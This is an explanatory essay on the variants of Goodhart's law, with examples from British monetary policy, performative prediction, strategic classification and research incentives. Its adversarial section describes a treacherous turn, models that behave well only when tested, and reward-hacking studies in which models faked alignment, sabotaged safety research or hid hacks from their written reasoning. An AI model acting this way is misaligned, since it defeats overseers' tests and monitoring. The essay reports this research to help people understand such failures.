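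Manheim's real cases fit this picture imperfectly. In one, described by the biologist Michael Eisen, two pricing bots on Amazon raised the price of an unremarkable biology book to tens of millions of dollars. Each bot computed its price from the other's by a fixed rule. If one bot charges 1 percent less than its rival and the other charges 25 percent more, each round multiplies both prices by about 1.24, and a $50 book passes $10 million in 58 rounds. Either seller could have tested its own rule against a fixed rival price and found nothing wrong. But two sellers were not essential, because the same thing would have happened if one company had run both bots, or if a single bot had raised its own last price by 24 percent each time.

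Overfishing is the other case. Fishers in each region can see their local catch, but the population collapses when the total across all regions passes a threshold, and it recovers very slowly. A single fleet that worked every region could make the same mistake if it did not know the threshold. What it would have is the total catch, in one set of accounts, and the power to reduce it. (Manheim adds that real fishers are usually selfish, which makes matters worse. A fisher who knows the limit may keep fishing because others will, and that is a problem of rivalry, not of accidental steering.)

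### Stopping short

One way to avoid danger at the extremes is *quantilization*, which Taylor proposed in 2016 and Cross and colleagues recommend. Instead of taking the option with the highest proxy value, a quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q. Suppose there are 10,000 options, and the one with the highest score is a disaster. A maximizer always chooses it, while a quantilizer with q = 1 percent picks from the top hundred and so chooses it 1 percent of the time. In general, quantilization makes no option more than 1/q times as likely as it would be under a random choice from all the options. When the proxy is sound, however, a quantilizer gets a weaker result. If the scores follow a standard normal distribution, the highest score averages 3.85 and the top hundred average about 2.7.

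*Early stopping* means ending the optimization before the goal's value starts to fall. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, a penalty for moving away from the starting model had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* proves a theorem, Goldilocks' Law, that gives some reason to expect a useful middle range of optimization pressure. Under a mild condition, any amount of information about the goal, however small, is enough for some proxy, at some level of pressure, to do better than acting without information.

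Finding that level is harder. Neth suggests stopping as soon as things get worse, building a better proxy and starting again. Someone must be able to tell that things are getting worse, though the effects may be delayed or have another cause. If fish recover slowly, it may be too late by the time anyone notices. A developer can also gather fresh judgments and retrain the proxy, so that the tested range moves with the optimizer. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same distance d into k rounds adds βd log k to the final gold score in reinforcement learning.

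These remedies work only if someone can apply them to all of the optimization pressure, as a developer can by halting a training run. In the example of the eleven firms, each firm has already stopped at one unit, so there is no extreme choice for a quantilizer to avoid. Manheim therefore recommends quantilizers against overoptimization by a single system but not against failures that arise from interaction. Even where quantilizers help, the risk grows with the number of choices. If a hundred quantilizers each have a 1 percent chance of picking a disaster, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will. One quantilizer that makes a hundred such choices runs the same risk, but its owner can shut it down after the first bad sign.

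### One owner, one contractor, many firms

Extremal Goodhart needs only one optimizer. The farmer, the language model and the owner of eleven factories all fail without anyone else's involvement, through model insufficiency or regime change. A more capable optimizer makes the failure worse unless the proxy improves too or someone limits how hard the optimizer pushes it.

Extremal failure does not require a second agent with a different goal, but adding one can remove a safeguard. Suppose the owner pays a contractor for each unit. At the eleventh unit, the owner's result falls to −6 while the contractor's pay rises, so the contractor has no reason to stop even if it knows the threshold. An owner who knows the threshold can still prevent the loss by paying for no more than ten units.

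This failure does not require many actors either, but they can make it worse in two ways. Together they can cross a threshold that each is too weak to reach alone, and they can leave nobody able to see the total pressure or reduce it. The second effect comes from the number of actors, because it occurs even when their total pressure is the same as a single owner's. It does not depend on competition, since the eleven firms wanted the same thing. Competition would add another problem, because rivals who would lose ground by stopping might cross a threshold that all of them could see.

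## Causal: changing the measure without changing the goal

The person who took up basketball to get taller raised the proxy, skill, without changing the goal, height. Causal Goodhart also covers actions that break the connection between the proxy and the goal.

Among the scored candidates, one who scored 3 was worth 1.5 on average. If someone instead picks a candidate at random and writes 3 on the score sheet, that candidate is worth 0 on average, like any other random candidate. With U for the score and V for the goal, statisticians write the first average as E[V | U = 3] and the second as E[V | do(U = 3)], where "do" means that someone set the value instead of observing it.

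### Where the regulator intervenes

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three structures. In the table, C is a third variable and an arrow means "affects."

| | Links beforehand | What the regulator sets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cause | C → goal, C → proxy | C | Both may change, but they no longer vary together |
| Intermediary | goal → C → proxy | C | The proxy changes and the goal does not |
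| Metric manipulation | any | the proxy | The proxy changes and the goal does not |

Their example of a shared cause is a pair of tests that both reward skill at taking tests. Suppose each score is the sum of that skill and an ability specific to that test, all equally variable, so that the scores have a correlation of 0.5. A teacher then drills the students until all of them are equally good at taking tests. Now the scores differ only because of the separate abilities, so the correlation drops to zero. The students may do better on both tests, but a school will make worse predictions if it continues to use one score to predict the other.

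Fever is an example of an intermediary. A doctor wants to clear an infection and uses a thermometer to track it. The infection raises the patient's temperature, which raises the reading. Aspirin lowers the temperature, and so the reading, but the infection is still there.

Metric manipulation is the crudest of the three. When a teacher changes the grades on a report card, the students learn nothing from the change, and the grades no longer measure learning.

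A mistaken belief about the causal structure is not enough to produce causal Goodhart. If a regulator overlooks an intermediate variable but only uses the proxy for selection, that variable adds noise, and the failure is regressional or extremal.

### Windmills that slow the wind

Causal Goodhart can also happen to someone who understands the situation perfectly. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a regulator who uses a model of wind speed to decide where to build windmills. Windmills slow the wind, so building many of them can invalidate the model.

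Suppose a survey of a site estimates 10 units of power per windmill. That is right for a single windmill, but each additional one lowers the output of every windmill by 1, and building one costs the equivalent of 3 units. An owner who knows all this builds four, which produce 7 units each for a total profit of 16. The survey's estimate is now wrong, as the owner knew it would be. An owner who trusted the survey might build ten, which would produce 1 unit each and lose 20 in total.

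Manheim nevertheless calls causal Goodhart "always a mistake of understanding" in the online essay *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*. The two claims can both be true, because the relationship collapses for both owners but only the one who failed to foresee the collapse loses money. Manheim's example also involves a failure of foresight, in which someone kills birds that eat crops without realizing that the birds also eat other pests. Manheim thinks caution helps less here than with regressional or extremal failures, because a planner who tries to limit side effects has to predict them with the same faulty causal model.

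### Sampling a high score or producing one

Garrabrant gives a test for telling causal Goodhart from the other variants: it disappears if one samples a world where the proxy is already high, instead of making it high. Someone who picks a skilled basketball player at random will probably get a tall person. (A later scheme, *Goodhart typology via structure function and randomness*, defines every Goodhart failure as a disappointing attempt to change the proxy. That would exclude the best of a hundred candidates, where nobody changed anything.)

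By this test, competition that only selects among existing firms cannot cause causal Goodhart, because selection does not change how those firms earned their profits. This holds whether an investor picks last year's most profitable firms or a market closes the least profitable ones. The survivors may still disappoint because they were lucky or because the proxy fails at extremes. If they raise their prices once their rivals are gone, profit may stop reflecting good service, but that results from their actions rather than from selection alone.

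Firms can cause causal Goodhart by acting to raise their scores or by copying the winners. Suppose 50 of 100 firms are well run. Forty of these have grand headquarters, which they can easily afford, as do 10 of the 50 badly run firms. An investor who sees a grand headquarters can be 80 percent confident that the firm is well run. The other 40 badly run firms then conclude that grand headquarters bring success, and build their own without meaning to fool anyone. Now 90 firms have one, of which 40 are well run, so the investor's confidence should fall to 44 percent. Because 50 percent of all firms are well run, a grand headquarters has become a slightly bad sign.

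Competitive selection includes copying as well as survival, and the copying can cause causal Goodhart. Even an exact copy of a good firm may fail if copying changes the surroundings. A café that thrives alone on its street may not survive once nine identical cafés open beside it.

### British money after 1971

Goodhart's own case involved many actors. The 1975 paper that introduced the law, which Goodhart (1984) reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management*, examined what happened in Britain after a 1971 policy change. Until then, the authorities had capped bank lending, and the clearing banks (the large retail banks) had fixed their interest rates by agreement. The new policy, Competition and Credit Control, ended both arrangements. The authorities meant to control credit mainly through interest rates. The Bank of England's economists had equations that used incomes, prices and interest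 rates to predict how much money people would hold.

The equations soon failed for M3, a broad measure of money that includes interest-bearing deposits. Hacche's 1974 Bank of England paper, *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, fitted an equation to data from 1963 to 1971 and found that it underpredicted M3 in nine of the next ten quarters. Between the third quarter of 1971 and the first quarter of 1974, M3 grew by about 75 percent. M1, a narrow measure that leaves out time deposits, grew by only about 20 percent, and its equation remained much more accurate. Hacche concluded that the clearing banks had made large deposits more attractive by competing for them for the first time.

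Goodhart (2014), in *Competition and Credit Control*, explains why the Bank had not predicted this. The cartel had kept the gap between lending and deposit rates constant, so the Bank could not learn from the old data what a change in the gap would do. Once the cartel ended, the banks narrowed the gap to win market share, and at times deposit rates rose above lending rates. A company could then borrow £1 million at, say, 10 percent, deposit it at 11 percent and gain £10,000 a year. M3 rose by £1 million although the company spent no more than before. This practice, nicknamed the merry-go-round, helped M3 grow at an annual rate of almost 30 percent over half a year in 1973. Goodhart considers much of that growth artificial. The Bank's main tool for draining funds from the banks, a call for "special deposits," made the problem worse by narrowing the gap further.

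In Britain, the relationship first broke because of a banking reform, before anyone had made M3 a target, so the usual story about monetary targets does not quite fit the dates. Hacche's equation was already failing in late 1971. According to *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987* (Hotson, 2010), the government first published a target in July 1976, a year after Goodhart stated the law. Hotson quotes Denis Healey, the Chancellor who published it, as saying that the Bank and the Treasury had worked to undisclosed targets since 1973.

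The international evidence points more toward targeting as the cause. In an encyclopedia entry on the law, Goodhart recalls that in most countries the relationship broke down most severely for whichever measure of money the central bank had chosen as its target. But central banks tended to choose the measure with the most stable record, and part of a good record is luck. Regressional Goodhart alone would therefore make the chosen measure fall further short of its past record than the others. Goodhart describes the original sentence as a throwaway line based on limited observation, so it probably can't be used to determine how much each mechanism contributed.

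According to the same entry, the law contains the core of the *Lucas critique*, named after the economist Robert Lucas. When a policy changes, people behave differently, which changes the statistical relationships that economists estimated under the old policy. Suppose firms hire more workers when prices rise unexpectedly, because they mistake the rise for extra demand. The records will show low unemployment in years of high inflation. If a government then raises inflation on purpose every year, firms will learn to expect it and stop hiring extra workers, without any intention of frustrating the government.

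Economists usually address this by modeling the behavior behind the relationship. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) applies this approach to prediction. The modeler works out how people would respond to each candidate formula, then chooses the one that predicts best given those responses. This requires knowing how much money or effort the responses would take. The Bank did not know this in 1971 because the gap between rates had never moved.

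### Predictions that change what they predict

Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example of causal Goodhart in 2017. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a large class of such examples. A prediction is *performative* if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

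Let θ stand for the settings of a predictive model, and D(θ) for the population that results from using it. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures the model's error on a case z. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the population it has produced:

θ_stable minimizes E[ℓ(z; θ)] over θ, with z drawn from D(θ_stable).

Retraining a stable model on fresh data therefore returns the same model. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest loss when each model is judged on the population that results from deploying it, so z is drawn from D(θ), which changes with θ.

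Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and their formula also works for loans. A bank divides its borrowers into two equal groups and predicts that a fraction ½ + θ of the first group and ½ − θ of the second will repay. If predictions had no effect, the true fractions would be 70 and 30 percent. But a group with a higher predicted repayment rate gets lower interest rates, which make repayment more likely, so the true fractions are ½ ± (0.2 + 0.2θ).

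| Model | θ | Predicted repayment | Actual repayment | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on old data | 0.20 | 70% and 30% | 74% and 26% | 0.194 |
| Retrained once | 0.24 | 74% and 26% | 74.8% and 25.2% | 0.189 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% and 25% | 75% and 25% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% and 17% | 77% and 23% | 0.183 |

The optimal model gets the two groups' repayment rates wrong but still has the lowest error, because its exaggerated predictions push those rates further apart and make individual borrowers easier to predict. Even without competitors, a bank that treats accuracy as a proxy for good lending can improve the proxy by driving more of its weaker borrowers into default.

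*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) calls a firm's ability to steer the population in this way *performative power*. A firm without it can only predict. Suppose ten lenders share the single bank's influence, so that repayment depends on the average of their predictions. If each lender minimizes its own error given what the others do, all of them choose θ = 0.2/(1 − 1.1 × 0.2) ≈ 0.256. Each lender gains little from steering, so most of the deliberate steering disappears and they end up close to the stable model, even though their predictions together affect repayment as much as the single bank's did.

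Retraining does not always converge. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and small changes to the model change the population only slightly. Navigation apps can violate the last condition. Suppose a main road always takes 30 minutes, while a country lane takes 10 minutes plus half a minute for every driver on it. After a day when the lane was empty, an app predicts 10 minutes for it and sends all 100 drivers that way, so the drive takes an hour. The next day it predicts an hour for the lane, everyone takes the main road, and the lane is empty again. A prediction of 30 minutes for both roads would come true if 40 drivers took the lane, but an app that learns only from the day before never makes that prediction.

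*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to argue that performative prediction is more than a repackaging of Goodhart's law, since the drivers manipulate nothing. The lack of manipulation distinguishes it from adversarial Goodhart, but not from causal Goodhart, which doesn't require the people being measured to manipulate anything. The mathematics of performative prediction also covers people who game a prediction, which Perdomo and colleagues treat as a special case. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) points out that the framework makes assumptions about how smoothly people respond and leaves out what they want.

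### Were the banks adversaries?

The banks' goals matter for classifying Goodhart's case. Garrabrant considers adversarial Goodhart the main mechanism behind the original law, and Goodhart's later work partly supports this view. The encyclopedia entry mentions people's incentive to adjust their behavior to meet a target, and Hennessy and Goodhart model the law with agents who falsify their data to get better predictions.

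The banks of 1971 to 1973 do not fit that description well. They had their own goals and were not always candid with the Bank. In 1969, they resisted handing over figures on unused overdrafts because they suspected that officials would use them to control the banks. But no bank stood to gain from a higher M3 in itself, and any targets were secret. The banks bid for deposits to take business from one another, and would presumably have done so even if nobody at the Bank had been watching M3. By contrast, a player who lies about his height would have no reason to lie if coaches stopped caring about height.

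The Bank changed the incentives at the end of 1973 by introducing the "corset," a penalty on banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too much. A bank that disguised its deposits to escape the penalty would have been gaming a measure.

Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions allow both classifications. A collapse is causal if the regulator's action brings it about, and adversarial if an agent with different goals does. The 1971 reform was the regulator's action, and the banks had different goals. (They acknowledge in a footnote that their categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed.) Causal is the better label if "adversarial" means exploiting someone's reliance on a proxy. The choice of label matters in practice because secrecy can protect a measure from people who would game it, but could not have protected M3 from banks that were ignoring it.

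### What one actor can do and what a crowd adds

Causal Goodhart needs only one optimizer, such as the doctor with the aspirin or the owner of the windmills, as long as that optimizer intervenes.

A second agent with a different goal is not necessary, but it can intervene in ways the regulator did not choose or expect, even if it does not care about the proxy. For example, a single large bank could also have broken the M3 equation by changing its interest rates for its own reasons.

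Causal Goodhart doesn't need many rivals either, and selecting among rivals does no causal damage until someone acts or copies. But rivals can intervene in ways that a single actor would avoid. A bank with the whole market would have had little reason to pay customers to borrow its money and deposit it again. If each windmill has a different owner, the seventh still earns 1 unit more than it costs, so the owners build seven instead of four. Total profit falls from 16 to 7, even though every owner has the correct figures.

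A crowd also makes causal mistakes harder to catch in advance. A single optimizer can often try an intervention on a small scale first, as a doctor can test a drug on a few patients. But one driver who tries the country lane will find that it takes ten and a half minutes, and it will take longer once the other 99 hear about it and start using it too.

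## Adversarial: a second agent with its own goal

The agent in adversarial Goodhart cares about the proxy because a regulator relies on it, whereas the British banks of 1971 did not care about the proxy. The agent's goal must differ from the regulator's, but the agent need not want to harm the regulator.

Manheim and Garrabrant divide this variant by what the regulator does. If the regulator only selects, and the agent acts in anticipation of that selection, they call it *adversarial misalignment*. If the regulator gives the agent an incentive to raise the proxy, they call it a *cobra effect*.

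### Campbell's law

The psychologist Donald Campbell wrote that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures." Manheim and Garrabrant named their model of adversarial misalignment after Campbell. In the model, R stands for the regulator, A for the agent, and X for something that raises the regulator's proxy without serving the regulator's goal:

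M_R = G_R + X

M_A = G_A · X

The agent sees the regulator's proxy, M_R, then chooses its own metric, M_A, and uses it to filter the options before the regulator selects.

Suppose a supplier decides which products to show a buyer. G_R is how useful a product is to the buyer, X is how polished it looks, and G_A is the supplier's profit on it. The buyer's score is the sum of usefulness and polish. Let all three quantities be independent and follow the standard normal distribution. Over the whole catalogue, M_A is no guide to profit. A high value can come from a profitable, polished product or from a drab one that loses money, since two negative numbers also have a positive product. The correlation between M_A and G_A is therefore zero. (Manheim and Garrabrant allow X to have any mean, but the correlation is zero only if that mean is zero.)

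Now the buyer keeps only products that score at least 2, about 8 percent of them. This selects for polish as well as usefulness, so average polish rises from 0 to 1.32. Few products with low polish remain, so a high M_A nearly always means a high profit, and the correlation between M_A and profit rises to about 0.87. Manheim calls the agent's choice of metric "purely parasitic" because the metric is useless to the agent until the regulator selects.

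The supplier can exploit this by showing the buyer only products with an M_A of at least 1. These are the averages for the products that the buyer then accepts:

| | Buyer's score | Usefulness | Polish | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier shows everything | 2.64 | 1.32 | 1.32 | 0 |
| Supplier filters by M_A | 2.75 | 1.01 | 1.73 | 1.25 |

The accepted products score higher than before but are less useful.

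The supplier filters by M_A because doing so earns it more, not because it wants to hurt the buyer. If it chose an equally small part of the catalogue for profit alone, the buyer's average would stay at 1.32 and the supplier would earn 1.73 on each accepted product. But the buyer would accept only 79 of every 1,000 products shown, for a total profit of about 136. Filtering by M_A gets 149 accepted, for a total of about 186. The buyer loses because the supplier cares about getting products accepted, and this can happen with one supplier and no competitors. A supplier who wanted the buyer to have useful products would filter by usefulness, and the buyer would gain.

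### Cobra effects

In the story behind the name, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras. Some people bred cobras to collect it, and India ended up with more cobras than before. Manheim and Garrabrant represent the reward as a change to the agent's goal, from G_A0 to

G_AR = G_A0 + M_R.

In a *normal cobra effect*, the agent then finds Y, another cause of the proxy, which the regulator had overlooked or which had never varied. Here Y is the number of farmed cobras. Before the reward, nobody had a reason to farm cobras, so a dead cobra meant one fewer in the wild. Suppose catching a wild cobra takes eight hours, raising one takes one hour, and the reward is worth two hours' wages. If G_A0 is only the dislike of work, hunting a cobra is worth 2 − 8 = −6 and breeding one is worth 2 − 1 = 1. So nobody hunts, and a single breeder is enough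 to make the count of dead cobras misleading.

In a *non-causal cobra effect*, the incentive has the same form but the agent selects instead of intervening. Suppose a hospital pays a surgeon based on the survival rate of patients. Healthy patients survive 90 percent of the time and frail ones 60 percent, and the surgeon sees equal numbers of each, so the survival rate is 75 percent. If the surgeon turns away every frail patient, the rate rises to 90 percent, although no patient's chances have improved. The rate always reflected both the surgeon's skill and the patients' health, but the surgeon's selection has made it reflect health more.

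Manheim describes a real case that also has a single manipulator. Some electricity grids use an optimization program with publicly known criteria to decide which power plants run and what price they receive. A company that owns plants or power lines can schedule maintenance to move the price, as Enron did (legally, according to Manheim).

Suppose a grid needs 100 megawatts. One company owns two 50-megawatt plants that cost $20 per megawatt-hour to run, and the grid operator has a backup plant that costs $100. The program pays every running plant the cost of the most expensive one in use. When both of the company's plants are running, the price is $20 and the company makes no profit. If the company closes one for maintenance, the backup plant starts, the price rises to $100, and the remaining plant makes a profit of $4,000 an hour. The program still finds the cheapest way to run the available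 plants, but it takes the list of available plants as given, and the company can change that list to profit from higher prices.

### An adversary inside the optimizer

In these examples, the second agent is a person or company that is there from the start. The harder case is a single powerful optimizer with no other agents around, but Garrabrant places two failures of this kind under the adversarial variant.

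One adversarial case is the *treacherous turn*, in which an AI system behaves well while it is weak and pursues its own goal once it is strong enough. The developer wants a system that always does what people want, but the proxy measures only whether it does so in training, where it has no power to take over. A system with a different goal has a reason to score well in training, so a good score no longer distinguishes it from a system that shares the developer's goal.

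The other arises inside a search. For example, an ideal predictor would consider every program that could have produced its data and trust those that have predicted best so far. One of those programs might predict accurately for a while to gain influence, then use false predictions to manipulate the world. A search for plans could go wrong in a similar way. Garrabrant imagines asking for a plan to reach Mars and receiving one that involves building a superintelligence, which gets people to Mars but also kills them.

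On this reading, the second agent arises within whatever the one optimizer is training or searching through.

The opposing reading is that only one optimizer was ever involved. Training raises a score, the score contains errors, and training finds them, as it found the grass in the cow pictures. Manheim gives this reading some support in a reply to the online post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, arguing that all multi-agent failures are single-agent failure modes caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to describe training that does not depend on which reading is right. It measures the pressures that make some of a model's traits more common during reinforcement learning. A trait that earns a higher score can spread whether or not the model has any goals.

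The choice of reading mostly affects how far a developer can trust tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of situations. If those situations are scattered at random, 300 random tests have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. But if the model can recognize a test and misbehaves only when it isn't being tested, no number of tests will find the misbehavior. A clean result is therefore almost no evidence against an adversary, even though it is good evidence against a scattered error. Repairs may also be less reliable against an adversary. Correcting a scoring error removes that error, but an agent that wanted the score for its own purposes may look for another way to get it.

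Neither reading involves a competitor, and neither fits every case. The one-optimizer reading fits the cow detector because the detector had no goal. But a system may behave differently when it believes nobody is checking, in order to protect a goal. Calling that "an error in the score" is accurate but omits the goal, which is what the developer most needs to know about.

### Models that game their grading

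When Gao and colleagues measured how reward models fail, they left out adversarial Goodhart because they thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate the proxy. They warned that their curves might no longer hold once models were able to do so.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a language model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and afterward it also sometimes pretended to share its developers' aims and tried to sabotage safety research. Errors in the coding score don't easily explain these other behaviors, because the score did not reward them. They fit better with the idea that the model had learned something general about how to treat the people grading it. Because the researchers told the model how to cheat, the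 experiment is better evidence about what follows from cheating than about how often models cheat unprompted.

Dragan and Popa (2026) reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google's model tried to game its grading in rare cases during training, but did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it.

Google also examined a small training run, separate from its production models, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from the model's safety card. During the run, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent, while words associated with hacking fell by 61 percent in its reasoning. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the penalty was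 not applied to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning.

If the 26 percent means 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, silent hacks rose from 11 to 46 while admitted ones fell from 89 to 80. Someone who counted only the admitted hacks would have concluded that the model was improving.

A single optimizer is enough to explain these figures, even if the model never intended to deceive anyone. The penalty discouraged words about hacking, so training favored whatever produced fewer of them, and dropping the words was apparently easier than dropping the hacks. But the practical result resembles deception, because reading the model's reasoning became a worse way to catch it hacking.

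NIST, the US standards institute, asks that the scoring in AI evaluations capture what the evaluator intended and resist gaming by the models it scores. A scoring function could meet the first requirement on every answer an honest model would give and still fail the second.

### Many applicants and no rivalry

Many people can game the same measure without competing with one another. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule f that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) each applicant. Contestant, who stands for the whole population of applicants, can change an applicant's features from x to y at a cost c(x, y). Moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so an applicant changes features whenever doing so gains acceptance at a cost below 2. Jury wants its decisions to match what the applicants deserved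 before they changed their features.

Their example is a school that notices that children from homes with many books do well. If it admits children on that basis, parents can buy an attic full of books that nobody reads. Suppose the children who will do well are exactly those whose homes have at least 100 books, admission is worth 2 to a family, and each book costs 0.05. A family will buy up to 39 books to get in, since 40 would cost as much as admission is worth. If the school requires 100 books, every family that starts with 61 or more gets in.

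The school can correct for this by requiring 139 books. A family that started with 100 buys 39 more and gets in, while a family that started with 99 would need 40 and doesn't bother. The school now admits exactly the right children, even though the rule is public and everyone near the cutoff games it. But the qualified families have to buy up to 39 useless books each.

Hardt and colleagues prove that Jury can come close to the best possible result efficiently when costs are *separable*, meaning that they take the form

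c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}.

The books fit this form because the cost depends only on the difference in price between the two collections. For general cost functions, even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable unless P = NP. They also tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier when there was only a little gaming and when their estimate of the spammers' costs was partly wrong. A spammer loses a lot by changing some features. For example, a message meant to spread a link to malware has no purpose without the link.

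Applicants in this game do not compete with each other, because one family's books do not affect another family's admission. Each of a thousand families makes the same decision it would make alone. The number of wrongly admitted children grows with the number of applicants, but the proportion stays the same.

The three opponent-driven failures in Manheim's list also need only two parties, a victim and an opponent. In *adversarial optimization* (Manheim's other name for adversarial misalignment), for example, the opponent can make regressional Goodhart worse without lying. Suppose a buyer has one option that is worth 1 and knows its value exactly. An opponent adds ten worthless options, and the buyer estimates their values with normally distributed errors. If the errors have a standard deviation of ½, one of the worthless options looks best 21 percent of the time. If the opponent finds worthless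 options that are harder to judge, so that the errors have a standard deviation of 3, this rises to 99 percent.

Input spoofing involves lies, such as fake product reviews or stock market orders that a trader places only to cancel. Filtering can be as simple as discouraging dissatisfied customers from writing reviews. In goal co-option, the opponent might change the victim's reward function, training labels or output.

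Manheim looked for failures that need three or more parties. An early draft of the list, *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, says such failures may exist but reports finding none. The published paper leaves the question open. Larger populations do contain more agents that could be exploited. Manheim expects agents that model their opponents more accurately to exploit simple ones, and fast systems to exploit slow ones. In an AI-run economy, the companies still using last year's models might be the easiest to exploit.

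### Is this one category or several?

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be useful, and that it is defined in terms of agents, while regressional and extremal Goodhart, and perhaps causal, are defined in terms of statistics. Categories defined in different ways are hard to prove mutually exclusive or complete. The post partly withdraws both objections, accepting that there may be no single formalism that covers Goodhart's law and calling the adversarial category a good one that needs subdividing.

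One subdivision in the post separates incentives that reward the wrong final result from incentives that are wrong only along the way. An example of the second kind is an income tax that takes 10 percent from people who earn up to some limit and 15 percent from those who earn more. If the limit is $50,000, someone who earns $50,000 keeps $45,000, while someone who earns $51,000 keeps $43,350. A taxpayer near the limit has a reason to work less, and doing so deceives nobody. Another question in the post is whether an AI system that tampers with its own reward signal belongs in the same category as executives at the US mortgage company Fannie Mae, whose bonuses encouraged them to inflate reported earnings.

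The objection about definitions is correct, but it does less damage if the adversarial variant is about who makes the relationship fail and the other three are about how it fails. The two can then be combined:

| How the relationship fails | Without a second agent | Through a second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The best of 100 scores owes a lot to luck | A surgeon turns away frail patients |
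| Extremal | An owner starts an eleventh factory, unaware of the threshold | A contractor produces the eleventh unit because each unit earns a fee |
| Causal | A doctor treats an infection with aspirin | A breeder raises cobras for the reward |

Better data and more cautious optimization help with the failures in the left column. For those in the right column, the options are to change what the agent wants, make the proxy harder to game, or keep the proxy secret. Secrecy is the weakest of these. Hardt and colleagues point out that rules leak and that outsiders can often work them out from past decisions, and Garrabrant doubts that secrecy would work against a superintelligent adversary. Stronger selection can also help an adversary, because it is easier to tamper with a few options that have extreme scores than with all of them.

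The objection that the category is too broad is stronger. Designing a surgeon's pay and protecting a reward function from hackers both involve someone with a different goal, but they have little else in common. This breadth doesn't matter when asking whether competition is necessary, however, because the answer is the same for every case in the category.

### What each arrangement allows

One optimizer alone cannot produce adversarial Goodhart. This is partly a matter of definition, since a failure with no second agent would fall under one of the other three forms. Starting with only one optimizer offers little protection in practice, because a sufficiently powerful training or search process may create the second agent itself.

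Adversarial Goodhart needs only a regulator and one agent with a different goal. How bad the failure gets depends on how far their goals differ, how well the agent understands the proxy and how easily the agent can influence it. If an AI-run economy merged all its companies into one, the owner would still have to judge the company's AI manager by some measure, and a manager with other goals could game that measure.

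One agent gaming the rule is enough. Having more agents can make the problem worse, since more of them may look for loopholes and one that finds a loophole can tell the rest, but a single agent that searched as hard would find as many. The families buying books also weren't competing with each other, because each could have declined to game the rule without losing anything to a neighbor. If the school had only fifty places, they would be competing, because a qualified family that bought no extra books could lose its place to one that did.

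## Selection among rivals as a source of pressure

Limiting the school to fifty places gives honest families a reason to buy extra books too. But with or without the limit, the measure fails because people buy books to get in, so competition is better understood as a source of optimization pressure than as a fifth variant of Goodhart's law.

Selection among rivals can drive any of the four variants of Goodhart's law. Suppose a university keeps closing whichever of its labs publishes the fewest papers. Some of the surviving labs were merely lucky (regressional). After decades of closures, the survivors may use hastier methods than any lab used when paper counts were still a fair guide to good research (extremal). A new lab may notice that successful labs split their results into many short papers, and do the same because it believes this makes research better (causal). Another lab may do so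 because it knows the university counts papers (adversarial).

### How careless methods spread among honest labs

Selection can spread a practice that nobody adopted to raise a score. It needs three conditions, which Darwin set out for living things: individuals differ, the differences affect how many successors they have, and successors resemble their predecessors. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, applied these conditions to research methods. In their model nobody cheats, but some labs are less careful than others, the less careful ones publish more, and students who start their own labs keep their supervisors' methods.

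The model has 100 labs that test hypotheses, of which only 10 percent are true. Each lab has a *power* W, the probability that it recognizes a true hypothesis, and an *effort* e between 1 and 100, which stands for the care it takes. The probability that it mistakes a false hypothesis for a true one is

α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e),

and the probability that it begins a study in any given time step is 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e. More effort thus means fewer mistakes but also fewer studies. Labs can publish new positive results but not new negative ones.

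After each step, one lab closes and another founds a successor. The model draws ten labs at random and closes the oldest, then draws ten again and lets the one with the most credit for its publications reproduce. The new lab inherits its parent's effort, with a 1 percent chance of a small random change. In the main runs, power stays at 0.8 and effort starts at 75. The formulas then give these averages for a single lab:

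| Effort | Studies per 100 steps | False positive rate | Papers per 100 steps | Share of papers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62 | 5% | 7.8 | 36% |
| 15 | 76 | 20% | 19.9 | 69% |
| 1 | 100 | 67% | 68 | 88% |

A lab with an effort of 74 publishes 0.6 percent more than one with 75. The difference is too small to notice, but it makes the hastier lab slightly more likely to pass on its methods, and the same is true of each further drop in effort. Smaldino and McElreath ran the model 50 times for a million steps each, and effort collapsed. With effort that low, the labs produce 8 true findings per 100 steps instead of 5, but they also produce 60 false ones instead of 3, and readers can't tell which are which.

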